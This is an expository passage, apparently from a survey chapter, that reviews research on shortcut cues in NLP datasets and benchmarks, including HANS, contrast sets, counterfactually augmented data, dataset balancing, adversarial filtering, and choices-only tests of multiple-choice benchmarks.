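| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
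|---|---|---|---|
| DA, which ignores word order | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM, which reads words in order | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN, which uses grammatical structure | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 16% | 4% | 16% |

All four models behaved almost as if they applied the rules, though BERT made some exceptions. It correctly rejected 39% of pairs like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists". But its accuracy was 0% when the only change in the hypothesis was that the subject and object were swapped. Earlier work had found that the same version of BERT could distinguish subjects from objects, so it probably had the relevant information but had not learned from MNLI how to apply it to inference.

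HANS is also harder than MNLI for people. Mechanical Turk workers who passed some simple checks were 76% accurate, and three people trained in linguistics averaged 97%. Unlike the models, the workers did equally well on entailments and non-entailments, so they were not following the overlap rules.

### Adding the missing counterexamples

McCoy and colleagues then retrained the models on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates, half of them counterexamples to the rules. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to almost 100% for every rule and both labels, while its accuracy on MNLI changed only from 84.1% to 84.4%. DA still failed on most of the lexical overlap counterexamples because its design prevents it from distinguishing "the doctor paid the actor" from "the actor paid the doctor".

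BERT could have achieved this by memorising the templates. To check, McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the added data and tested the models on those. When they withheld the pairs in which the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, BERT's accuracy on these still rose from 0% to 100%. On another dataset, made up of comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", its accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on short sentences but only from 26% to 33% on long ones.

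The added data also created a new shortcut. BERT originally classified correctly every pair like "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". When McCoy and colleagues withheld this template from the added data but kept the one in which a passive premise does not entail the hypothesis, BERT's accuracy on these pairs fell to 0%. It had probably learned that a passive premise means non-entailment.

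This experiment does not show how many counterexamples a model needs. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) varied the share of counterexamples, using two small recent language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Singh reduced MNLI to two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and split the pairs at the median into high and low overlap. A pair fits the shortcut if it has high overlap and is labeled entailment, or has low overlap and is labeled non-entailment.

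When 99% of the training pairs fitted the shortcut, Llama was 95.8% accurate on test pairs that also fitted it and 81.1% on a balanced test, where overlap did not predict the label. Gemma's figures were 93.7% and 82.3%. When none of the training pairs fitted the shortcut, Llama did 17.1 points worse on pairs that fitted it than on the balanced test. The gap between the two tests therefore changed with the share of counterexamples in training, but much of its growth came from better scores on pairs that fitted the shortcut, and accuracy on the balanced test fell only modestly. Singh trained each model from only one random starting point, so small differences may be due to chance.

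### UNMASK: finding the cues automatically

HANS tests three rules that its makers already suspected models of using. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a four-stage method that searches for cues without a list of suspected ones, then tests whether a model uses them.

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads batches of examples without their labels and suggests superficial patterns. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any example, such as whether the hypothesis contains "no", "not" or a similar word.
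2. The program corrects faulty code, merges duplicates and runs the remaining patterns on 5,000 training examples. It keeps those that are associated with a label in two separate parts of this sample. It measures the association by the *odds ratio*, the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent.
3. The program checks whether the trained model chooses the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong. GPT-4o then edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the label. If the probability that the classifier gives to the associated label falls by more than 3 points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, the program concludes that the classifier uses the pattern.
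4. The confirmed patterns divide the training data into groups, which existing methods can use to make the classifier less dependent on them.

On MNLI, GPT-4o suggested 625 patterns, and the program reduced these to ten. They included three measures of word overlap, negation in the hypothesis, and a hypothesis much longer than its premise. The program confirmed that BERT used nine of the ten and that RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive initial training, used six. Removing the overlap from pairs that shared more than two words had the largest effect, lowering the probability of entailment by an average of 15 points. RoBERTa apparently did not use three combinations of words that led BERT to predict contradiction.

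Neither model appeared to use the pattern in which the premise has a word such as "always" or "every" and the hypothesis has a word such as "never" or "no". This pattern had the highest odds ratio, 10.0, and Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a strong cue in the data need not influence a model. The evidence for this is thin, because only 27 edited pairs were available, and a test with that few would detect an effect of the observed size only about a third of the time. The average fall was 7.4 points, nearly the same as the 7.9 points for negation, which the program confirmed with 421 pairs.

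The effects of individual patterns are also uncertain, because GPT-4o often removed several at once and may have changed other things too. A human reviewer checked 50 edited NLI pairs and found that the original label was still correct in 45. A control experiment on film reviews is more reassuring. Words such as "excellent" and "terrible" predicted the label, but the program did not detect that BERT depended on any of the 13 patterns tested. This makes sense if BERT could still recognise the opinion after the edit reworded it.

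Ravuru and Srivastava then used the confirmed patterns to retrain the models on MNLI. The method that worked best on HANS combines the main model with a small one that sees only the patterns. Because the small model already predicts labels from the patterns, the main model gains little by learning them too. The method also gives more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. BERT's overall accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%.

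These gains are much smaller than the gain from adding HANS-like pairs, partly because those pairs came from the same templates as the test. Reweighting MNLI also can't add the kinds of counterexample its workers rarely wrote. RoBERTa did better than the retrained BERT even without this retraining, so a model's initial training can also reduce its reliance on overlap.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first two stages on RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot replies. They found that length, formatting and apologetic refusals were associated with the preference labels, but did not test whether any reward model used these cues.

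## Small edits that flip the label, and the limits of balancing

Annotators who write each alternative from scratch leave clues to its label in how they write it, as SNLI's annotators did. One way to avoid this is to edit an existing item just enough to change its label. The topic, length and most of the wording stay the same, so a model can't use them to tell the two versions apart. Researchers have used such edits to build both test sets and training sets, and the evidence that they help is stronger for test sets.

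### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes that dataset builders alter some of their test items by hand, usually so that the correct answer changes. The altered versions of one item form a *contrast set*.

In the dataset NLVR2, for example, a model sees two photographs and decides whether a sentence about them is true. One sentence correctly says that two chow dogs of similar colour and pose are face to face in one image. The experts made it false by changing "two" to "three", the dogs to cats, or "similarly-colored" to "differently-colored". Alternatively, they kept the sentence and replaced a photograph with a similar one that the sentence didn't describe. A model that answers "true" whenever the sentence and the pictures both contain dogs gets the original right but wrongly accepts the version with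 three dogs.

The main score, *contrast consistency*, is the share of sets in which the model gets the original and every altered version correct. A model guessing "true" or "false" at random would get an original and two altered versions all correct one time in eight. Gardner and colleagues altered items from ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. The scores in the table are percentages, but the measure varies by task.

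| Dataset and task | Original items | Altered items | Fall | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 15.3 | 30.1 |
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 9.6 | 77.8 |
| MATRES: which event came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 9.9 | 40.6 |
| UD English: which word does a phrase modify? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 18.7 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM: does an argument support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 4.6 | 78.8 |
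| DROP: counting and arithmetic about a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 25.7 | 39.0 |
| Quoref: who or what does a passage refer to? | 70.5 | 55.4 | 15.1 | 29.9 |
| ROPES: applying a passage to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 15.2 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 15.0 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO: is an answer about time plausible? | 38.0 | 14.0 | 24.0 | 8.0 |

The consistency scores also show how the models failed. On IMDb, BERT got 6.2% of the original reviews and 15.8% of the altered ones wrong, and it got at least one review wrong in 22.2% of the pairs. The two error rates add up to 22.0%, so BERT can hardly ever have got both reviews in a pair wrong. When it failed on a pair, it almost always gave both reviews the same label, even though the edit had reversed the correct one.

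The grammar test shows this even more clearly. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning "with" belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". Guessing between two plausible choices would get both sentences right 25% of the time. The program got both right only 17.3% of the time, although the same type of program scores 95.7% on a standard test of English grammar. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it mostly attached the phrase to whichever word usually goes with "with", regardless of what came after "with".

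Altered items could be harder than the originals. To check, the researchers answered questions from four of the datasets themselves, avoiding those they had written. They scored lower on the altered items than on the originals, by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 on ROPES and 6.8 on Quoref. Extra difficulty may therefore explain part of the models' 15-point fall on Quoref, but little of their falls on the other three datasets. The researchers did not run this check on DROP or MC-TACO, where the models' scores fell most. Some DROP edits deliberately added a step of reasoning, though the model did better on these (67.5) than on edits that changed the order of events (47.3).

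Contrast sets avoid the selection problem that complicates CounterAnimal, because nobody chose their edits by looking for a particular model's mistakes. But like challenge sets, they cover only the cues their makers thought to vary, so Gardner and colleagues accept that a high score can't rule out a fault. They also advise against training models on similar sets, because those could introduce new shortcuts.

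### Edited reviews as training data

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, did use such edits for training. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to make negative film reviews positive and positive ones negative, while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. In one review, a worker replaced "worst" with "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. They called the result *counterfactually augmented data*, which pairs each original with a revised version that has a different label.

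Horror films tend to get bad reviews in the original data, so simple classifiers learned to associate "horror" with negative reviews. Workers who edited a review to flip its label had no reason to remove the word, so it appears in both versions, once with each label. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, as it is for water when ducks and other birds are on water equally often.

The table gives the accuracy of two models on original and revised test reviews. The SVM is a simple classifier that adds up weights for individual words.

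| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The last two rows are the fair comparison because they use the same number of reviews. Replacing half of the original reviews with revised ones lowered each model's score on original reviews by less than two points. It raised scores on revised reviews by 33 points for the SVM and 9 points for BERT.

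Some of that gain probably comes from learning how these workers edit. BERT could tell original reviews from revised ones with 77.3% accuracy, and the SVM trained only on revised reviews did badly on the originals. Text from other sources is a better test of the augmented data. Training on it raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Across five types of model and these three sources, the augmented data led to higher accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons.

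Kaushik and colleagues also had workers revise SNLI pairs, changing either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels. Three of the five versions of each pair share a hypothesis but have different labels, so the hypothesis alone is much less predictive of the label. A hypothesis-only model trained on 8,300 unrevised pairs was 60.2% accurate on SNLI. When it was trained on a mix of 8,300 original and revised pairs, its accuracy fell to 44.0%.

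### Why edited training data can disappoint

A dataset with weaker clues doesn't necessarily produce a better model. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 original and revised pairs and tested it on MNLI, whose premises come from other kinds of text. It did no better than when trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. Adding the revised pairs did improve on training with the 1,700 originals alone, but people take about as long to edit a pair as to write a new one, and new pairs worked just as well.

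This may be partly because edited pairs repeat most of their text. The augmented set had about 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with about 60,200 in the ordinary set. Huang and colleagues also tested the models on pairs with "and false is not true" added to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the answer. RoBERTa did worse on these pairs when trained on the augmented set than when trained on either the ordinary set or the 1,700 originals alone.

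Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how editing can teach a model to ignore relevant words. Suppose the premise describes a woman whose two children are eating pizza, and a worker changes the hypothesis from "The two children near the lady are eating something" to "The two children near the lady are drinking something". The label changes from entailment to contradiction. Only the verb differs between the two versions, so a model trained on such pairs learns to give no weight to "two", which appears with both labels. It may then accept a hypothesis about three children, which also contradicts the premise.

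Features that a minimal edit leaves unchanged, including core features, can't help a model choose between the original and the edited version. For a similar reason, an encoder trained with contrastive learning suppresses features that the negatives share with the anchor.

Joshi and He show the effect in a simple linear model with two sets of core features and one set of spurious features. Before editing, every feature correlates with the label. If the edits change only the first core set, each value in the second appears once with the original label and once with the opposite one. The second core set and the spurious features then have no correlation with the label, so the model ignores both. Joshi and He calculate that editing in this way does more harm than good if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the core features' signal, measured by the squared distance between the class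 averages. A direct calculation from their stated assumptions gives 50%, so the existence of a threshold is more certain than its value.

To test this on real text, they sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs plus 700 edited pairs of one type. For comparison, they also trained it on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The table's columns show accuracy on test pairs made with different types of edit.

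| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Number changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Edits that replace a word | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Edits that replace a phrase | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on examples with inserted words improved accuracy on test examples with inserted words, but reduced it by 14 points on those with changed negations. This fits the explanation, although the edited sets also contain less varied text, which may account for some of the loss. Training on replaced phrases lowered accuracy less, probably because phrase replacement covers many kinds of change. On BoolQ, by contrast, training on word replacements improved accuracy on all five types of test edit.

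Accuracy on MNLI also rose when Joshi and He included more types of edit while keeping the amount of data fixed at 1,400 SNLI pairs. Edited data beat the same amount of ordinary data up to about 2,000 pairs, after which ordinary data did better. Joshi and He suggest that additional ordinary pairs keep introducing new core features, whereas additional edits mostly repeat the same few types.

Editing also brought back an old shortcut, which is to predict contradiction from negation. Adding "not" is an easy way to contradict a sentence, and workers do it whether they edit or write from scratch. Among pairs with a negation in the hypothesis, contradictions were even more common in the augmented data than in the original pairs. When Joshi and He tested the models on MNLI pairs that contain a negation but aren't contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% with ordinary training to 55.7% with augmented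 training.

### Edits made by machines

Joshi and He suggest that language models could produce more varied edits for people to label. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) later moved away from minimal edits by steering a language model to rewrite a review with the opposite sentiment while keeping some resemblance to the original. Training on these looser rewrites improved sentiment classifiers on both familiar and new kinds of review, and in some settings it worked better than training on human edits. A looser rewrite changes more core features at once, so a model is less likely to neglect them. But shortcuts can change along with the core features, so looser rewrites lose some of the control that makes minimal edits attractive.

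Language models have trouble controlling even edits that are meant to be small. In Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK (2026), GPT-4o's edits often removed several cues at once, and the edited text sometimes no longer matched its label. If edits like these went into training data, some labels would be wrong, and it would be unclear exactly which features had changed.

A label-preserving edit for images deals with neglected features more directly. A swan is recognisable by its head, neck or wings, but a classifier may depend on only one of these. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) find the regions of an image whose removal pushes the classifier towards another class, for example from "goose" towards "coot". They cover these regions and train the classifier on the altered image with its original label, so that it has to use what remains visible. They report gains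 for one CLIP model of 5.7% on ImageNet and 18.0% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of the same kinds of object. The method covers whatever the classifier depends on most, so it does not distinguish a shortcut from a core feature.

### Competency problems and the z-statistic

Editing and balancing both require deciding which correlations a dataset should not contain. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue for a strict standard under which no single word should give any information about the label in a task meant to test language understanding. Even "amazing" should appear equally often in positive and negative reviews, because it can follow "not" or be sarcastic, so a competent reader waits for the context. A *competency problem* is a task that meets this standard.

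Their standard leads to a simple test. Suppose a word appears in *n* items, a share *p* of them has a particular label, and the share expected without any bias is *p*₀. The z-statistic is

z = (*p* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation. If a word appears in 100 items, 60 of which have one label, and the expected share is half, then z = (0.6 − 0.5)/√(0.25/100) = 0.1/0.05 = 2. If the word appears in 10,000 items and the share is still 60%, z is 20. SNLI has three labels, so the expected share is a third, and 60 items out of 100 would give a z of about 5.7.

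A z of 2 would be weak evidence in SNLI, which has about 28,000 different words. Even if none were biased, about 640 would reach 2 for a given label by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore set a much higher threshold, equivalent to a z of about 5. Many words still exceed it, including very common ones such as "for" and "to", which are associated with neutral, and "there" and "near", which are associated with entailment. A frequent word can have a high z and still be a poor guide to the label, because z measures how sure one can be that a cue exists. The cue's strength is measured by the likelihood ratio.

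These weaker cues do seem to affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave ALBERT, a language model trained on SNLI, single words in place of sentences. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher with the high-z words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

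They suppose that such cues arise when a writer discards some items that don't fit a habit. If the writer rejects a fraction *r* of the negative reviews containing "amazing" and keeps all the positive ones, 1/(2 − *r*) of the remaining reviews with that word are positive. Rejecting half of the negative ones makes this share 67%. Collecting more reviews from the same writer doesn't change the share and only makes the bias easier to detect.

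The same reasoning shows when editing helps. Suppose 60% of the reviews containing a word are positive, and an editor keeps the word but flips the label in a fraction *s* of them. The positive share among the edited reviews is then 0.6(1 − *s*) + 0.4*s*. If *s* is one half, the share is 50% and the cue disappears. If *s* is 1, the share is 40% and the cue reverses, so combining the edited reviews with an equal number of originals restores the balance. This is why adding the revised reviews neutralised "horror". The calculation doesn't cover the words that editors insert or delete, which can create new cues.

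Gardner and colleagues therefore advise editors to flip the label about half the time, independently of which words they change. The contrast-set edits support this. In BoolQ, edits flipped the label 43% of the time for the median word, and almost no words in the edited questions were detectable cues. In IMDb, every edit flipped the label, and the edited reviews had as many detectable cues as the originals.

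### Balancing too little and too much

In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue that balancing single words is not enough. They illustrate this with a training set of four short reviews.

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so every word has a z of zero. But a model can still memorise pairs of words. If it learns that "very good" means positive, it will get "not very good" wrong. Removing this shortcut would require balancing pairs as well, then groups of three, and so on.

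That process also removes what the model should learn. In the table, the combination of two words is the whole meaning of the review, so if "not bad" appeared equally often with both labels, a model could learn nothing from it. Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text removes all the signal from any dataset. They leave open whether some intermediate level removes every shortcut and keeps enough signal to learn from, and whether an algorithm could find that level.

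Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that complete balance would be desirable. People rely on defaults when context is missing, assuming, for example, that someone who received a gift is pleased or that a question about the president is about the current one. These assumptions are sometimes wrong, but a model that had never seen the correlation would have no sensible guess. Schwartz and Stanovsky would prefer datasets with richer context, and models that can decline to answer or ask for clarification. They accept that balancing can remove some shortcuts and improve generalization. Their objection to perfect balance as a goal does not apply to balancing a known artifact such as "cat" in SNLI.

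### Informative words and words that matter

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) distinguishes two properties that people tend to conflate when they call a feature "spurious". A feature is *informative* if it helps predict the label. The label is *invariant* to a feature if changing only that feature would not change the label.

In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict a positive review, the first because reviewers like pizza. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. Suppose 80% of pizza reviews are positive and 80% of sushi reviews are negative. The food then helps predict the label, even though changing the food doesn't change the label, and the correlation could easily reverse among people who prefer sushi. The link between "amazing" and praise would break only if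 the word changed meaning or people began to use it differently, for instance with more negation or sarcasm.

A word can also affect the label without predicting it. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of reviews that say the food "is great", "isn't great", "is disappointing" and "isn't disappointing". Half of the reviews with "great" are positive, so the word meets the standard for a competency problem, yet swapping it for "disappointing" always flips the label. This balance requires half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones to use a negation, which real reviewers don't do. Eisenstein concludes that almost every real dataset will fail the standard, usually for reasons unrelated to bias. He recommends focusing on words like "pizza", which predict the label but don't affect it.

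His distinction doesn't settle every case. Adding "not" to a sentence can change the correct label, so the label isn't invariant to "not" any more than to "amazing". But "not" is also the best-known artifact in SNLI. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features like "not", which the label depends on, are more common in language tasks than features like "pizza". A model should use them but not rely on them alone. Balancing "not" across the labels would stop it from working as a shortcut, but the model would still need examples that show how the word changes the meaning of a sentence.

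## Multiple-choice questions and their wrong answers

In most of the language datasets described so far, a model judged one item at a time. A multiple-choice question puts the right answer next to several wrong ones, called *distractors*, so the model can also compare the options. A cue then only has to make one option stand out from the others in the same question. Distractors are hard to write because they must be wrong but plausible.

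### Two endings for one story

The *story cloze task* (2016) tests common sense. Each question gives the first four sentences of a story and two possible endings. In one story, John acts silly to get the attention of a girl at work, and she tells him to grow up. He confesses that he wanted her to like him more. The right ending is "The girl found this charming, and gave him a second chance." The wrong one is "John was happy about being rejected."

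Workers on Mechanical Turk wrote 49,255 five-sentence stories. For some of these, other workers saw only the first four sentences and wrote a right and a wrong ending. As in SNLI, the same person wrote both. Each ending had to include a character from the story and make sense on its own. Nine simple methods of solving the task all scored close to chance.

Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, still found a shortcut. They trained a simple classifier that was given one ending at a time, without the story. It used the ending's length, short word sequences (with each noun, verb, adjective and adverb replaced by its part-of-speech tag) and four-character sequences. It classified endings as right or wrong with 64.5% accuracy. In the actual task, exactly one of the two endings is right, so when the classifier gave both the same label,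 the researchers reversed the less certain one. This raised its accuracy to 72.4%, only 2.3 points below the best published result.

Wrong endings were slightly shorter than right ones, with fewer pronouns and more negative words such as "hates". Schwartz and colleagues describe these differences as stylistic. But the four-character sequences the classifier used can include pieces of words, such as "hate", so it may have used some of the content too.

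Another comparison suggests that the workers' instructions caused much of the difference. A classifier could also tell the right endings from the endings that story writers gave their own stories, with 68.5% accuracy, although both kinds complete the story sensibly. The story writers' endings averaged 11 words, compared with 8.75 for the right endings and 8.47 for the wrong ones.

Schwartz and colleagues also trained a language model on the full stories. Choosing the ending whose probability increased most when the story was included gave 67.7% accuracy. Adding the language model's scores to the classifier's features gave 75.2%, a record for the task, although the classifier alone reached 72.4% without the story.

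### Using a model to filter the distractors

Rowan Zellers and colleagues tried to remove such cues automatically when they built SWAG (2018) and its successor HellaSwag (2019). In both, a model reads the start of a scene and picks the most likely continuation from four options. The right ending comes from a real text, and a language model wrote the other three. Machine-written text has quirks that another model can learn to detect, so the researchers used *adversarial filtering*, which works roughly as follows.

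1. A language model writes many wrong endings for each scene. Three of them join the real ending to make a question, and the rest are spares.
2. The program splits the questions at random into two parts. It trains a second model, the *discriminator*, on the first part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. The discriminator scores the endings in the second part. The program replaces the wrong endings that were easy to recognise with spares that the discriminator finds more convincing.
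4. The program makes a new split, trains a new discriminator and repeats the process until the discriminator's accuracy stops falling.

The split is necessary because a discriminator could memorise the questions it trained on.

Filtering removes only the cues that its discriminator can detect. Suppose half of the machine-written endings repeat a phrase and the other half mention a person who isn't in the scene. Model A detects only the repetition, and model B detects only the absent person. Each model rules out the endings with the flaw it detects and picks at random from the rest. With three randomly chosen distractors, both models are about 47% accurate. If A is the discriminator, the filter leaves only distractors that mention an absent person. A's accuracy then falls to 25%, which is chance, while B's rises to 100%.

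A model with the same design or training data as A would probably miss the same flaws and score badly too. A filtered test can therefore penalise models similar to the discriminator, as CounterAnimal probably did with CLIP models. B's perfect score would be equally misleading, since it comes from detecting a quirk of the generator.

SWAG's filter became outdated within months of the dataset's release, when BERT answered the questions nearly as accurately as people. For HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues used a stronger generator and made BERT the discriminator, and BERT then did far worse than people. BERT had helped to choose the distractors, so its lower accuracy does not show how hard HellaSwag is for unrelated models. Filtering also favours distractors that look convincing, and some of these may be acceptable endings.

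### Answering without the question

The usual check for cues in the options is a *choices-only test*, which hides the question from the model, much as a hypothesis-only test hides the premise. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. They trained it on a benchmark's own training set if there was one, and otherwise on half of the test questions, keeping the other half for testing.

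The last column of the table adjusts for guessing. It is (accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance), which is 0% for random guessing and 100% for a perfect score.

| Benchmark | Options | Accuracy without the question | Adjusted for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4 | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag, a cleaned subset of HellaSwag | 4 | 93% | 91% |
| TruthfulQA v2, on common misconceptions | 2 | 83% | 66% |
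| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 4 | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 10 | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA, graduate-level questions | 10 | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro, questions about images | 10 | 51% | 46% |

On MMMU-Pro, the model saw neither the question nor the image.

Earlier researchers had found that a model prompted with only the HellaSwag endings could be up to 70% accurate, so they selected a subset, GoldenSwag, with fewer such problems. Prompted models did worse on GoldenSwag, as intended, but the trained classifier did better on it than on HellaSwag. The selection had made the cues less useful to a prompted model without removing those that a model could learn from the data.

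Chandak and colleagues suspect that distractors written by language models make the problem worse. MMLU-Pro, for which GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra distractors, revealed more about the correct answers than MMLU did. A version of MMLU whose questions and options were all written by a language model revealed even more, with a classifier accuracy of 61%. But MMLU-Pro also has fewer easy questions and more options per question, so comparing it with MMLU does not isolate the effect of who wrote the distractors.

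### Trained classifiers and prompted models

A classifier trained on the options alone learns which cues mark the right answer in that particular benchmark. A model that takes the test in the usual way has not had this training, unless the questions were in its original training data. When Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B only the options from MMLU-Pro, it was 23% accurate when prompted and 41% accurate after training, compared with 10% for guessing. The trained score shows that the dataset contains usable cues, while the prompted score reflects what the model can do with the options using the knowledge and tendencies it already has. As with other partial-input tests, neither score measures how much a model relies on the cues when it is given the whole question.

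This distinction may explain why results on MMLU-Pro disagree. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, prompted 27 models on 15 benchmarks without training them on the options. After the same adjustment for guessing, most models gained less from MMLU-Pro's options than from MMLU's, while the trained classifier showed the opposite pattern. GPT-4 Turbo's distractors may have a consistent style that a classifier can learn to associate with wrong answers, but a prompted model has not been trained to do so. Most models still beat guessing on MMLU-Pro, and two Mistral models gained more from its options than from MMLU's.

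Raman and colleagues also measured how much the options help when the model can see the question. Suppose a question has *k* options, and a model's accuracy is *F* when it has to write its own answer and *M* when it can reason about the options. If it could only guess whenever it didn't know the answer, its multiple-choice accuracy would be *F* + (1 − *F*)/*k*. They call the excess over this figure exploitation:

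exploitation = *M* − *F* − (1 − *F*)/*k*

For example, a model that writes the correct answer 60% of the time should score 70% with four options if it guesses at random on the rest. If it scores 90%, its exploitation is 20 percentage points.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters typically scored 30 to 40 points higher when they were shown the answer options than when they weren't, before the correction for guessing. The gaps tended to be larger for *reasoning models*, which write out steps before they answer. In the cases where reasoning models were right with the options and wrong without them, they had worked out an answer first and then chosen the closest option only about 23% of the time.

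"Exploitation" is a broad term for this gap. It includes substituting each option into an equation, which takes some mathematical skill but wouldn't help someone who had no options. A program graded the written answers, so a correct answer in a form it couldn't read would also have widened the gap. Still, when models had to reason before they saw the options and then choose immediately, their multiple-choice scores predicted their scores on open questions well. Much of the advantage therefore came from reasoning about the options.

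In another test, Raman and colleagues replaced one option in each question with a version of "none of the above". In four-option questions, this new option was correct a quarter of the time. When models saw only the options, the change reduced the reasoning models' lead over the other models from 12.6 to 5.3 points. The reduction is hard to interpret because the new option removed one cue but also added an attractive wrong answer. Reasoning models chose it 56% of the time, often after writing that the question looked like a trick.

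### Inferring the missing question

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) argue in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* that a model shown only the answer options can sometimes work out what the question must have been and then answer it, so its success need not come from a superficial cue. They tested 12 models on 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks, with and without the question text. On ARC, a set of school science questions, GPT-5 was 55.7% accurate when shown only the options.

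They also compared each model's accuracy with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of 36 model-benchmark combinations when the question was included, but in only 15 of 36 when it was left out. Raman and colleagues had found that every reasoning model beat every non-reasoning model when given only the options. The two findings are compatible because reasoning models also differ from other models in their training, so turning reasoning on and off in the same model better isolates its effect.

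One researcher sorted 180 of the models' written explanations for ARC by strategy, half from right answers and half from wrong ones. In some, the model relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In others, it recalled facts, ruled out false statements, looked for patterns among the options or guessed the question. Shallow cues were more common when the model was wrong. When the model guessed a question, its guess had the same meaning as the real one in 83% of the right answers but only 9% of the wrong ones. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

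These explanations are imperfect evidence, because a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer. They did pass some checks, such as mentioning a cue that the researchers had planted in the options. The models may also have seen some of the questions in training, although none of their guesses at the questions matched the original wording exactly. If the explanations are roughly accurate, a choices-only score reflects both shortcuts and real knowledge. A model that infers the question from the options still has to know the answer, although its success doesn't show that it can read a question.

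Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, turned this distinction into an automatic check. In their example, the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might take a shortcut and choose the can because it is the only drink, or it might infer that the question is about recycling. Their program has three language models choose an answer and guess the question from the options, then takes a majority vote. It flags a shortcut if the answer is right but the guessed question does not match the real one. It flagged 21% of the questions in one of the 12 benchmarks they examined.

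With GPT-5 as the judge, the check agreed with human labels 82% of the time, compared with 64% for marking every question as free of shortcuts. But the human labels recorded only whether the guessed question matched the original, not how the model had found its answer. If a model used real knowledge to rule out false options but guessed the wrong question, the check would still report a shortcut.

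### Better distractors, free answers and option statistics

One remedy is to write better questions. BenchMarker also checks each question against 19 rules that educators use, such as having exactly one right answer, making every distractor plausible and matching the grammar of the options to the question. Every HellaSwag question it examined broke at least two rules. But models tended to do worse on questions with several writing errors, so following the rules may do more to make questions clear than to remove shortcuts.

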